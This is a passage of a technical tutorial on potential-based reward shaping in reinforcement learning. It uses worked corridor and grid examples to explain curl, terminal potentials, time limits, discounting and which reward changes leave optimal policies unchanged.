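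Now let an agent travel round the ring with γ = 0.9, earning 2 on every step and unable to turn back or leave. A potential of −20 at every state produces this reward, because 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. Any other rewards on the ring would also be a potential difference, because each state has only one infinite trajectory and therefore only one possible return. In mechanics such a push, like the one on the merry-go-round, is non-conservative. Here it is harmless because the agent has no choices for the reward to distort.

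The corridor becomes such a ring if someone locks the door to G. The forward bonus from the first section, 0.5 for moving from A to B and 0 for moving back, is then the gradient of Φ(A) = −2.63 and Φ(B) = −2.37. Each potential is minus the return from shuttling forever, starting in that state. Once the door is open, the bonus remains a potential difference only if the move from B to G earns −Φ(B) = 2.37, the return the agent gives up by no longer looping, but the forward bonus for that move is only 0.5.

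### Curl and holes

The force with components 5y and 10x, which did 5 joules of work per lap round a one-metre square, can also be tested by comparing two paths between the same points. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), it does 10 joules of work on an object that goes right and then up, but 5 joules on one that goes up and then right. The difference is the 5 joules gained per lap.

Jenner and colleagues define the curl of a reward function on a diamond, which is a pair of two-step trajectories with the same start and end. The curl is the return along one trajectory minus the return along the other. Ordinary graph calculus instead defines curl on a triangle, as the sum of the flows from i to j, from j to k and from k back to i. Since the flow from k to i is minus the flow from i to k, this sum compares the two-step route from i to k with the direct one. Rewards for opposite transitions need not be related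 this way, and the two routes would reach k at different times, which matters under discounting.

Suppose an agent can go from state X to state Y through either L or M. A designer adds a bonus of 0.5 to the first step of the L route and the second step of the M route. Without discounting, both routes give a bonus of 0.5, so the curl is zero. With γ = 0.9, the bonus on the M route is worth only 0.45 from X, so the curl is 0.05. If the task's own rewards favour M by less than 0.05, the agent will take the wrong route. Raising the M bonus to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 removes the difference.

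A conservative reward has zero curl on every diamond, but zero curl doesn't always make a field conservative, even for forces. For example, suppose a force in the plane pushes anticlockwise round the origin with strength 1/r at distance r. Round the edge of a small patch between two circles and two spokes, the work along the outer arc cancels the work along the inner arc, and the force does no work along the spokes because it points across them. The curl is therefore zero everywhere except at the origin, where the force isn't defined. But a full lap at radius r has length 2πr, so the force does 2π of work on it whatever the radius, and therefore can't have a potential. According to The King's University, such cases can't arise if every loop in the region can shrink to a point without leaving the region. This is true of a disc but not of a ring, because a loop round the hole can't shrink to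 a point without crossing it.

Lim's ring of four states is the graph version of this vortex. It contains no triangles, so the triangle curl is zero, but the flow still has no potential. Lim defines a hole as a region that remains uncovered once all the triangles are filled in.

For rewards, Jenner and colleagues require the graph to be diamond-complete, meaning that if the agent can move from a state to either of two others, some fourth state must be reachable in one step from both. Diamonds can then fill the area enclosed by any two infinite trajectories from the same starting state. The difference between their returns is the discounted sum of the curls of these diamonds, plus a remainder that shrinks to zero as more diamonds are added. If every curl is zero, the returns are equal and the reward is conservative.

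The condition holds whenever the agent can undo any move in one step, because the fourth state can be the one it came from. The curl then compares trips out and back. If every such trip from s earns the same amount, whichever neighbour the agent visits, the reward is a potential difference, and Φ(s) is minus that amount divided by 1 − γ², which is minus the return from repeating the trip forever. This result requires discounting. Suppose five states form a ring, with a reward of 2 for each clockwise step and −2 for each anticlockwise step. Without discounting, every trip out and back earns zero, and there are no other diamonds to check. The curl is therefore zero, even though a clockwise lap earns 10 and a potential difference would total zero over the lap. With γ = 0.9, a trip that begins clockwise earns 0.2 and one that begins anticlockwise earns −0.2, so the curl is no longer zero.

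Terminal goals usually violate the condition, because the agent can't leave them. In the corridor, the agent can go from B to A or to G, but A leads only to B, and G leads only to itself. The corridor also has no two different two-step routes between the same pair of states, so every reward on it has zero curl. This includes the forward bonus that makes the agent shuttle forever, so checking the curl would not reveal the problem.

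### Testing a bonus move by move

A more reliable test is to write down the equation γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') for every possible move, set Φ to zero at terminal states, and try to solve for the remaining potentials. F is a potential difference exactly when all the equations have a common solution, provided that the potential is bounded. It is easiest to work backwards from the goal. For the forward bonus of 0.5, the steps are:

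- B to G: 0 − Φ(B) = 0.5, so Φ(B) = −0.5.
- A to B: 0.9 × (−0.5) − Φ(A) = 0.5, so Φ(A) = −0.95.
- B to A: the shaping term should be 0.9 × (−0.95) + 0.5 = −0.355, but the designer set it to 0.

The last equation is out by 0.355, so no potential can produce the bonus.

Setting the penalty for the step back to 0.355 satisfies the failed equation. The agent then earns 0.95 in shaping reward whether it goes straight to the goal or never gets there. One lap still earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.355 = 0.18, but this only makes up for the delay to the bonuses ahead. The penalty of 0.5 that seemed natural in the first section was larger than necessary. It did no harm in that task, but the third equation is off by 0.145 with it, so by the converse theorem it would do harm in some other tasks.

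On the 20 by 20 grid where an agent learned to cycle, each move right or down, towards the goal, earned a bonus of 1, and γ was 0.99. The equations for these moves are consistent, and they fix the potential of every square. The same calculation then shows that the right penalty for a step back depends on where the agent is. It is 0.97 for a step away from a square next to the goal, but only 0.37 for a step back into the starting square, because an agent far from the goal loses more by putting off the many bonuses still ahead.

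Leaving aside moves into walls, that grid has 1,518 possible moves and 399 unknown potentials, so more than a thousand equations remain as checks once the others have fixed the potentials. A shaping term chosen without a potential in mind is unlikely to satisfy them all. A designer who can't list every move can still use equations from the moves the agent has made to show that a bonus is faulty, but not that it is sound, since the fault may lie in an unrecorded move. To study how badly a bonus fails, Jenner and colleagues split any reward into a potential difference and a remainder.

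### The comparison with gauge transformations

The potential in reward shaping may guide an agent while it learns, but it doesn't affect where an optimal agent goes. Gravity is a misleading model in this respect, because a stone falls in the direction in which its gravitational potential energy drops fastest. Jenner and colleagues draw a second comparison with mechanics that fits better.

Physicists can calculate the path of a thrown stone without using forces. They add up a quantity called the Lagrangian, which for a stone is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, over every moment of the flight. The total is called the action, which is unrelated to an agent's actions. Among all paths with the same start, end and duration, the stone takes one for which tiny changes to the path leave the action unchanged. In the analogy, the Lagrangian corresponds to the reward, the action to the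 return, and the stone's path to an optimal trajectory.

Suppose a physicist adds 3 times the stone's upward velocity to the Lagrangian. Over the flight, this adds 3 times the gain in height to the action. The paths being compared all have the same end points, so the action changes by the same amount for each, and the predicted path stays the same. Adding the rate of change of any other function of position and time also leaves the predicted path unchanged. Physicists call this a gauge transformation. An agent acts in discrete time steps and discounts future rewards, so Jenner and colleagues replace the rate of change of a function f with γf(t + 1) − f(t). With f(t) = Φ(s_t), this is the shaping term. Letting Φ depend on time, as it may in mechanics, or on the agent's actions gives two later extensions of potential-based shaping.

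Jenner and colleagues call the analogy "far from perfect". Time is continuous in classical mechanics and usually discrete in reinforcement learning, so some central results of mechanics don't carry over easily, including the Euler–Lagrange equations, which physicists use to calculate the path. Classical mechanics is also deterministic, whereas an agent maximises an average over random outcomes. That difference matters less for shaping, since the potentials cancel on every trajectory and so also on average. End points matter more, because a physicist fixes the end of the path before comparing alternatives, while an agent may choose where it finishes. A potential that differed between two possible endings would give the agent a reason to prefer one. Setting the potential to zero at terminal states removes that reason.

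## Other reward changes that leave optimal behaviour unchanged

Under the converse theorem, potential differences are the only terms a designer can safely add to every possible task, but many other changes are harmless in a particular task. For example, doubling every reward in the corridor adds 1 for entering G. This isn't a potential difference, but going straight to G is still the best policy.

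A reward change can be "harmless" in four senses. It may preserve the ordering of all policies or only the set of optimal policies, and it may do so in one environment with known transition probabilities or in every environment with the same states and actions. A change can be harmless in some of these senses but not others. In the table, "S'-redistribution", a term from Skalse and colleagues, means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same.

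| What stays the same | In one known environment | In every environment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy ordering | Potential differences, positive scaling and S'-redistribution, in any combination | Potential differences, positive scaling and some other changes; no complete list exists |
| Optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | All the changes in the cell above and more; no complete list exists |

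### Positive scaling

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, whatever the transition probabilities, so scaling satisfies all four claims. If entering G pays 2 instead of 1, going straight there from A is worth 1.8 instead of 0.9, and the policy that tosses a coin at B is worth 1.5 instead of 0.76. A negative factor would reverse the ranking of policies, and a factor of zero would make them all equally good.

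Adding a constant k to every reward, including the reward for the repeated move at a terminal state, is a special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has potential −k/(1 − γ).

Scaling the reward changes the behaviour of some agents that choose partly at random. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of ten times its advantage. At B, the two actions differ in value by 0.19, so the agent goes on to G with probability 87%. Doubling the reward doubles the difference and raises the probability to 98%. Skalse and colleagues proved that potential differences and S'-redistribution are the only reward changes that leave a Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged.

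### Redistributing reward among outcomes

Suppose a robot can pick up a cup with a quick grip, which holds half the time, or a slow grip, which always holds. The episode then ends. The quick grip earns 1 if it holds and 0 if the cup slips, an average of 0.5. The slow grip earns 0.4. If the quick grip's rewards change to 0.2 for holding and 0.8 for slipping, the robot earns more for dropping the cup than for holding it, but the average is still 0.5, so the quick grip is still the better action.

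If a better rubber pad makes the quick grip hold 80% of the time, the two rewards have different optimal actions. The same is true if the pad wears out.

| Chance that the quick grip holds | Quick grip, original reward | Quick grip, redistributed reward | Slow grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The two rewards favour the same action only while the chance of holding is between 40% and 67%.

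S'-redistribution leaves every action value unchanged as long as the transition probabilities stay fixed. But it preserves returns only on average, so an agent that cares about risk may act differently. If the quick grip gave a reward of 0.5 whether or not it held, an agent that judges actions by the worst half of their outcomes would switch from the slow grip to the quick one.

A reward for an impossible move can take any value, because it has no effect on the expected reward. In the corridor, a designer could give a reward of a million for jumping straight from A to G, and optimal behaviour would stay the same as long as that jump remained impossible.

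Designers can use S'-redistribution without intending to. Many programs define rewards using only the state and action, so they can't include γΦ(s') − Φ(s) directly. The natural substitute is its average over next states, γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that this combines a potential difference with S'-redistribution. The substitute leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in the environment whose transition probabilities the designer used to compute the average, but this may no longer be guaranteed if those probabilities change.

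### Which rewards rank policies alike in one environment

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. Researchers who study it need to know which rewards are interchangeable, because no amount of data may tell them apart. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards give the same policy ordering in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential differences, positive scaling and S'-redistribution, in any order. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state from where it starts. The result amounts to a single equation. There must be a positive number c and a potential Φ such that, for every state s and action a,

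E[R₂(s, a, s')] = E[c R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)],

where E is the average over next states.

These changes preserve the ordering, and a short argument proves that no others do.

1. Count how often a policy makes each move, giving less weight to later moves according to the discount factor. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for the move.
2. The counts that policies can produce form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two policies' counts also belongs to some policy. If two weighted sums rank every point of a convex set alike, one must equal the other times a positive number c, plus a constant.
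3. The reward R₂ − cR₁ therefore has the same expected return under every policy. Since the agent can reach every state, every action in every state must be optimal for this reward.
4. If V(s) is the optimal value of a state under R₂ − cR₁, each action's average reward must be V(s) − γE[V(s')]. This is an averaged potential difference with Φ = −V.

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) includes the last step as a lemma. The paper studies the reverse problem of which transition probabilities make the same actions optimal for every reward.

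The theorem depends on the ordering including policies that choose at random. Suppose three actions each end the episode, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Lowering the middle reward to 0.4 keeps the three actions in the same order. But a policy that chooses the first or third action with equal probability has an expected reward of 0.5, which is worse than the middle action before the change and better after it. Preserving the full ordering therefore requires keeping the relative sizes of the gaps between the actions' rewards.

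Preserving only the optimal policies is much easier. Skalse and colleagues show that R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ gives each state a number such that

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ is then the optimal value function of the new reward. A designer could choose any Ψ, pay each optimal action just enough to reach equality, and pay every other action anything less. With the three actions above, rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9 would do, with Ψ = 1. An agent that learned to avoid the worst action under these rewards, but never found the best one, would take an action worth nothing in the original task.

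The condition is also hard to use, because the designer must already know which actions are optimal. It still allows useful bonuses that are not potential-based. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) includes a proof that some bonuses preserve the optimal policies even though they cannot be written as a difference of potentials. With such bonuses, the total bonus an agent collects may depend on its actions, provided that the set of optimal actions does not change.

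Jenner and colleagues show that a term that preserves the optimal policies of every task it is added to also preserves the full ranking of policies in each task. As in the proof of the converse theorem, every policy is optimal when such a term F is the only reward, so F has the same expected return under every policy. Adding F to any other task shifts the expected returns of all policies by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

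### Two rewards that agree in every environment

Potential differences and positive scaling preserve the ordering of policies whatever the transition probabilities are, while S'-redistribution depends on those probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example of two rewards that rank policies alike in every environment but do not differ only by scaling and a potential difference.

In state X, action a may leave the agent in X or move it to state Y. Reward R₁ is 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving, while R₂ is 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. Both rewards are 0 for all other transitions.

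No combination of scaling and a potential difference turns R₁ into R₂. Moves from Y to itself and from Y to X have zero reward under both, so with γ = 0.9 the potential must satisfy 0.9Φ(Y) − Φ(Y) = 0 and 0.9Φ(X) − Φ(Y) = 0. Both potentials are therefore zero, which leaves only scaling, but the factor would have to be 0.5 for staying in X and 2 for moving to Y.

The two rewards nevertheless rank all policies alike. Suppose the action leaves the agent in X with probability 0.9 and moves it to Y with probability 0.1. Its average reward is then 0.95 under R₁ and 0.55 under R₂. Since nothing else is rewarded, a policy's expected return under either reward is the action's average reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes the action. The best policy under both rewards is therefore the one that takes it most. Other probabilities change the two averages, but both are positive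 if the action can lead to X or Y and zero if it can't.

In any single environment, R₂ is thus a scaled and redistributed version of R₁, as the ordering theorem requires, but the scaling factor varies between environments. It is 0.55/0.95 ≈ 0.58 in the case above and 1.73 if the two probabilities are swapped. Any positive number ε could replace 0.5 in the example, but zero could not, because in an environment where the action always stays in X, R₁ would give a reward of 1 and R₂ would give 0.

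The example works because the agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes. An agent that could choose the outcome would stay in X under R₁ and move to Y under R₂. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards agree on all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state, including those that no policy could produce, they differ only by scaling and a potential difference. The example also depends on the Markov assumption. If the action's outcome depended on how the agent had reached X, the agent could choose the outcome by choosing its route, and the two rewards could favour different routes.

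This does not contradict the converse theorem, which concerns terms that a designer can add to any reward without changing optimal behaviour. The difference R₂ − R₁ is a shaping term of −0.5 for staying and 0.5 for moving. Adding it to R₁ leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, but it can change which action is best in other tasks. Suppose the task also offers a second action in X with a reward of 0.7, and both actions always keep the agent in X. The first action gives a reward of 1, so it is the better choice. The shaping term reduces that reward to 0.5, and the agent switches to the second action, which still gives 0.7.

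### What remains open

Skalse and Abate leave open which pairs of rewards give the same ordering of policies in every environment, and write that an answer would need a closer analysis of how transition probabilities affect the ordering. There is also no known complete condition for two rewards to have the same optimal policies in every environment. The two conditions must differ, because rewards that always have the same optimal policies can still order other policies differently. Suppose every state offers four actions, with γ = 0.9. The first two give a reward of 100 or 101, depending on where they lead, the third always gives 1 and the fourth always gives 2. An agent that uses only the first two gets a return of at least 1,000. If it takes the third or fourth even once, its return from that point is at most 2 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 911. Neither is ever optimal, so exchanging their rewards leaves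 the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. But the exchange reverses the order of the policy that always takes the third action and the one that always takes the fourth.

Later research has focused on the related practical problem of inferring a reward that still works when the environment changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who share a reward but act in different environments. If at least two experts' environments differ enough, the inferred reward carries over to any transition probabilities. With one expert, they can guarantee this only for small changes. The second expert helps because a reward change that equals a potential difference averaged over one environment's outcomes usually doesn't equal one averaged over the other's, so fewer wrong rewards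 fit both experts' behaviour.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a condition on the environment for rewards that depend only on the state. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses which environments from a fixed, finite list to watch the expert in, and tries to keep the loss small even in the environment where the inferred reward does worst. These results concern what a learner can infer from particular data, and do not provide a general test for whether two given rewards agree in every environment. Both questions above appear to remain open.

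### The same bonus in two corridors

The previous section's bonus, 0.2 for every step towards the goal and nothing for the step back, left the corridor's optimal policy unchanged although it is not a potential difference. The ordering theorem explains why. The only choice is at B, so a policy's rank depends only on how likely it is to go on to G, and the bonus preserves the whole ordering. Moves never fail, so there are no outcomes among which to redistribute reward. The shaped reward must therefore be the task reward times some c, plus a potential difference. With Φ(G) = 0, the equations are:

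- A to B: 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.2
- B to A: 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B) = 0
- B to G: c − Φ(B) = 1.2

The first two give Φ(A) = −1.05 and Φ(B) = −0.95, and the third then gives c = 0.25. The bonus therefore has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the goal reward to a quarter of its size. For a bonus of size b, c is about 1 − 3.74b, which reaches zero at b = 0.27. Above that limit, the agent prefers to loop. At b = 0.5, c is −0.87, which is why the larger bonus in the first section reversed the order of the four behaviours.

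Now the door to G often jams, so each attempt to go through it succeeds with probability 0.2. After a failed attempt, the agent is still at B and has earned nothing. The rewards and the bonus are unchanged.

| Behaviour from A | Door always opens: task return | Door always opens: with bonus | Door opens one time in five: task return | Door opens one time in five: with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
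| Go to B and keep trying the door | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Shuttle between A and B for ever | 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

With the jammed door, the agent prefers to shuttle. The first two equations still hold, so the potentials are the same, but the average reward for trying the door is now 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The third equation becomes 0.2c + 0.8 × 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(B) = 0.24, which gives c = −0.13. The factor c is now negative, so the bonus reverses the ranking. The bonus is harmless only if the door opens on more than about 27% of attempts, so testing it on a well-oiled door would not reveal the problem.

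A potential difference leaves optimal behaviour unchanged for either door. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5, each failed attempt leaves the agent at B and adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 to its reward. The returns from A are still 0.64 for trying the jammed door and 0 for shuttling.

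## Discounting, the end of an episode and time limits

The potential differences that left the corridor's optimal policy unchanged all had zero potential at the goal and used the agent's discount factor. Either condition is easy to miss, and breaking either one can change the optimal policy. A designer who measures potential by closeness to the goal will want to give the goal the highest potential, and one who wants to reward progress may use the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), which leaves out the discount factor.

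### Potentials where an episode ends

Suppose the corridor also has a terminal state D, which gives no reward and which the agent can enter from A. Let Φ(D) = 2, Φ(G) = 1 and Φ(A) = 0. Φ(B) can have any value because it cancels. Moving to D now returns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while reaching G in two moves returns 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71, so the optimal agent moves to D. If both terminal potentials are zero, the returns are again 0 for D and 0.9 for G.

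In a continuing task, the agent would lose the potential of D on its next move, but here there is no next move. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the failure to the boundary term, which depends on the agent's actions whenever they influence where the episode ends. In his example, the agent can move from one state to either of two goals. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting state has zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

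The condition has to be on the potential itself. Ng, Harada and Russell required zero shaping reward on moves out of a goal, but without discounting, a goal that leads only to itself meets this requirement whatever its potential, because Φ(G) − Φ(G) = 0. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but he later found that this fails too. Under his proposal, the total shaping reward still depends on the potential of the last state before the end. Suppose Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2. The agent loses 1.8 on entering B and never gets it back, so reaching G is worth 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, and D, at 0, is better.

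Giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential doesn't work either when the agent discounts, because the boundary term then depends on when the episode ends. With a potential of c at both D and G, the return is 0.9c for ending at D and 0.9 + 0.81c for ending at G, so the agent takes the quicker exit, D, once c exceeds 10. A negative potential encourages the agent to delay the ending. With Φ(G) = −2, finishing at G is worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72, which is less than the 0 it gets from shuttling between A and B forever.

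Grześ gives a second example with two agents. The first agent can either end the game with 9 for both or start a matching game, in which both get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. No equilibrium ends in −10, because the first agent could get 9 instead. But if the game stops after two moves and the −10 outcome has a large enough potential, choosing different actions becomes an equilibrium. Without discounting, a potential of 25 turns −10 into 15, which neither agent can improve on.

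A zero terminal potential is correct even when the other potentials are negative, although the agent then earns shaping reward for ending an episode by failing. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), an agent crosses a grid that contains lava, and one of the potentials is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway there, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava ends the episode and earns 0.5, because the potential rises from −0.5 to zero. The discounted shaping total is 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the two outcomes differ only in task reward.

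Bahrpeyma warns that when a network learns the potential, the designer must explicitly set it to zero at terminal states, because training doesn't guarantee this. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero terminal potentials, giving up the guarantee of an identical optimal policy for a stronger effect on learning speed.

### A constant bonus for every step

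Designers often give a walking robot a small reward for every step it stays upright, or subtract a small amount from an agent's reward at each step to make it hurry. In a task that never ends, neither changes the optimal policy, because a constant reward is a discounted potential difference. For a bonus of 1 with γ = 0.9, the potential is −10 everywhere, and every return rises by 10.

In the corridor, the bonus stops when the agent enters G. Going straight there is worth 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.8, while shuttling forever is worth 10. A potential of −10 at A and B and zero at G would fix this by raising the shaping reward for the move into G from 1 to 10. The extra 9 makes up for the later bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. Without it, the bonus leaves the optimal behaviour in this corridor unchanged only if it is below about 0.11.

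A penalty per step can make the agent exit instead of going to G. With the exit to D available, a penalty of 2 per step makes exiting worth −2 and reaching G worth 0.9 − 3.8 = −2.9. The agent exits whenever the penalty exceeds 1 per step.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Sun and colleagues' earlier analysis of constant reward shifts lacked the condition on terminal states. Müller and Kudenko shift potentials to speed up learning, but only for non-terminal states. The problem also occurs in simulated robots. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a one-legged hopper without discounting, and it actively stayed in place, collecting the bonus for staying alive.

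Reward functions written by language models can contain the same mistake. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that the rewards their models generate do not enforce the discount correction, and that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

### When the discount factors differ

Suppose a designer uses Φ(s') − Φ(s) and trains an agent that discounts by 0.9. This shaping term is the correct one plus a remainder:

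Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + 0.1Φ(s')

The part in brackets is harmless, but the remainder is a hidden reward for visiting states with high potential. Let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(G) = 0. The agent collects a hidden 0.3 each time it enters B. If it goes straight to G, it collects this once, for a return of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. If it shuttles forever, it collects this every second move, for a return of 0.3/0.19 = 1.58, so it never finishes. In this corridor, the hidden reward changes the optimal behaviour only if Φ(B) is above about 2.1.

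Grześ lists Φ(s') − Φ(s) among the terms that are not safe in general under discounting, because a designer would have to fit them to the transition probabilities. A designer who tests this term by adding up the shaping rewards around loops without discounting will miss the problem, because they always sum to zero.

The opposite error is to judge a sound shaping term by its undiscounted total, which can make it look faulty. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits the correct term into Φ(s') − Φ(s) and a remainder of −(1 − γ)Φ(s'). Its episodes last at most 324 steps, with γ = 0.99, so if the potential never falls below −m, the remainders can add up to as much as 3.24m without discounting. A chart of raw totals would show 3.24 in shaping reward for an agent that stands still at a potential of −1 for all 324 steps, but the wait adds only 0.96 to the discounted return that the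 agent maximises. An agent that didn't discount would, however, have an incentive to wait.

### Cut-offs and true endings

Researchers usually stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps, and the agent's state at that point can have any potential. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes termination, where the state ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out although the episode could have continued. For example, an agent should optimise for exactly the set number of laps if a race terminates after them, but should drive as though the race will continue if the simulator truncates it there.

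A time limit can be part of the task. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can wait, which gives no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 at once and −1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can only stay put, so the remaining time must be part of the state. A state with no time left is then terminal, and its potential must be zero. The same position may have a different potential earlier in the episode, so the potential depends on time. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), setting the last potential to zero also works when episodes vary in length.

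In other tasks, the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience. Many learning algorithms use bootstrapping, which estimates the full return by adding the rewards so far to the estimated value of the state reached. Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping from the last state when a training limit cuts an episode short. With this method, a hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the method, particularly in tasks where agents reach the time limit more easily.

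Grześ says to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, cut-offs included, and Müller and Kudenko give the same advice. Combined with bootstrapping, though, it produces an error. Suppose training stops the corridor after the first move, at B, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5. The task value of B is 1, so its shaped value is 0.5. The estimated return from A depends on two decisions:

| At the cut-off | Potential of B kept at 0.5 | Potential of B set to zero |
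|---|---|---|
| Add the shaped value of B | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Add nothing | 0.45 | 0 |

The correct return is 0.9 if the task continues after the cut-off and 0 if it ends there. The designer should therefore keep the final potential when the algorithm bootstraps and set it to zero when it doesn't. Bootstrapping adds the shaped value of the last state s_T, which is lower than its task value by Φ(s_T). This difference cancels the potential left in the boundary term, so setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

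Software has to distinguish termination from truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines, uses a value of zero after termination and a separately supplied value after truncation. It can't use the next value in memory, because that value belongs to the next episode. Similarly, a shaping routine that read the next stored state at the end of an episode would wrongly include the potential of the next episode's first state in the shaping reward.

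A later cut-off does less harm because the leftover potential is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 82% of its size after 20 steps and about 4% after 324.

### Tasks without discounting

On the forked road, an unbounded potential grew as fast as discounting shrank it, so the boundary term never faded. An unbounded potential that grows more slowly does no harm. On an endless grid, for example, minus the distance to the goal has no lower limit, but an agent walking away from the goal adds only 1 to the distance per step. With γ = 0.9, a distance of 100 reached after 100 steps changes the return by less than 0.003.

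Without discounting, if every episode ends, the shaping return is Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). Giving all goals the same potential then leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, even if that potential isn't zero. Grześ derives this by treating a policy as a flow and counting the expected number of times the agent enters and leaves each state. These numbers are equal for every state except the start and the goals, so the potentials in between cancel. This leaves the average potential of the goals, weighted by how often the policy ends in each, minus the potential of the start. If all goals have the same potential, the result is the same for every policy that finishes, because without discounting the time of arrival doesn't matter.

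If a task has no discounting and no end, the total reward may be infinite, so researchers often maximise the average reward per step instead. Over n steps, undiscounted potential differences add (Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0))/n to the average, which shrinks to zero as n grows if the potential is bounded. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this form and observes that shaping leaves the expected total reward along a loop unchanged.

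The discounted form is the wrong one when the agent maximises average reward per step. Suppose G is no longer terminal and leads back to A with no reward. Going round all three states earns an average of 1/3 per step, and shuttling between A and B earns nothing. Now add 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(G) = 12. A full round loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 in shaping reward, for an average of (1 − 1.4)/3 ≈ −0.13. Shuttling loses 0.2 every two steps, an average of −0.1, so the agent now does better by avoiding the goal, because G's potential is so high.

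Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, present the first theory of shaping for average rewards. They turn advice written as a logical formula into a potential, for instance that a cleaning robot should always keep a person in view because litter tends to appear near people. When the advice was imperfect, the shaped agent still learned the optimal policy, and did so faster than an agent without shaping. An agent forbidden to break the advice didn't learn it. (Their potentials may depend on actions, so they recover the optimal policy by a correction after learning.)

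### Other ways of discounting

Discounting by the same γ for each step of delay is called exponential. People often behave as if they discounted hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes a common explanation, that the reward may disappear at a constant but unknown risk. Suppose a reward's chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The reward survives the first step with probability 0.7. If it does, the lower risk becomes more plausible, and the chance of surviving the next step rises to 0.76.

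Potentials can still cancel under any such scheme. Let d(t) be the weight on step t, with d(0) = 1. The agent receives the potential of a state on arrival, at weight d(t), and loses it on departure, at weight d(t + 1). To make the two equal, the designer multiplies the arriving potential by the ratio of the weights:

F_t = d(t + 1)/d(t) · Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)

With a general discount function d(t), the shaping term is [d(t + 1)/d(t)]Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t). Multiplying it by d(t) gives d(t + 1)Φ(s_(t+1)) − d(t)Φ(s_t), which sums over T steps to d(T)Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). For exponential discounting, the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) is always γ. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, it is 1/2 on the first move, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third, so the shaping term depends on the time step. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that the ratio generally varies with time, and that an early attempt at hyperbolic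 discounting in deep reinforcement learning overlooked the need for time-dependent policies. If an agent counts rewards fully up to some step and ignores them afterwards, the ratio is zero on the last step that counts. The shaping term on that step is −Φ(s_t), as though the next state were terminal.

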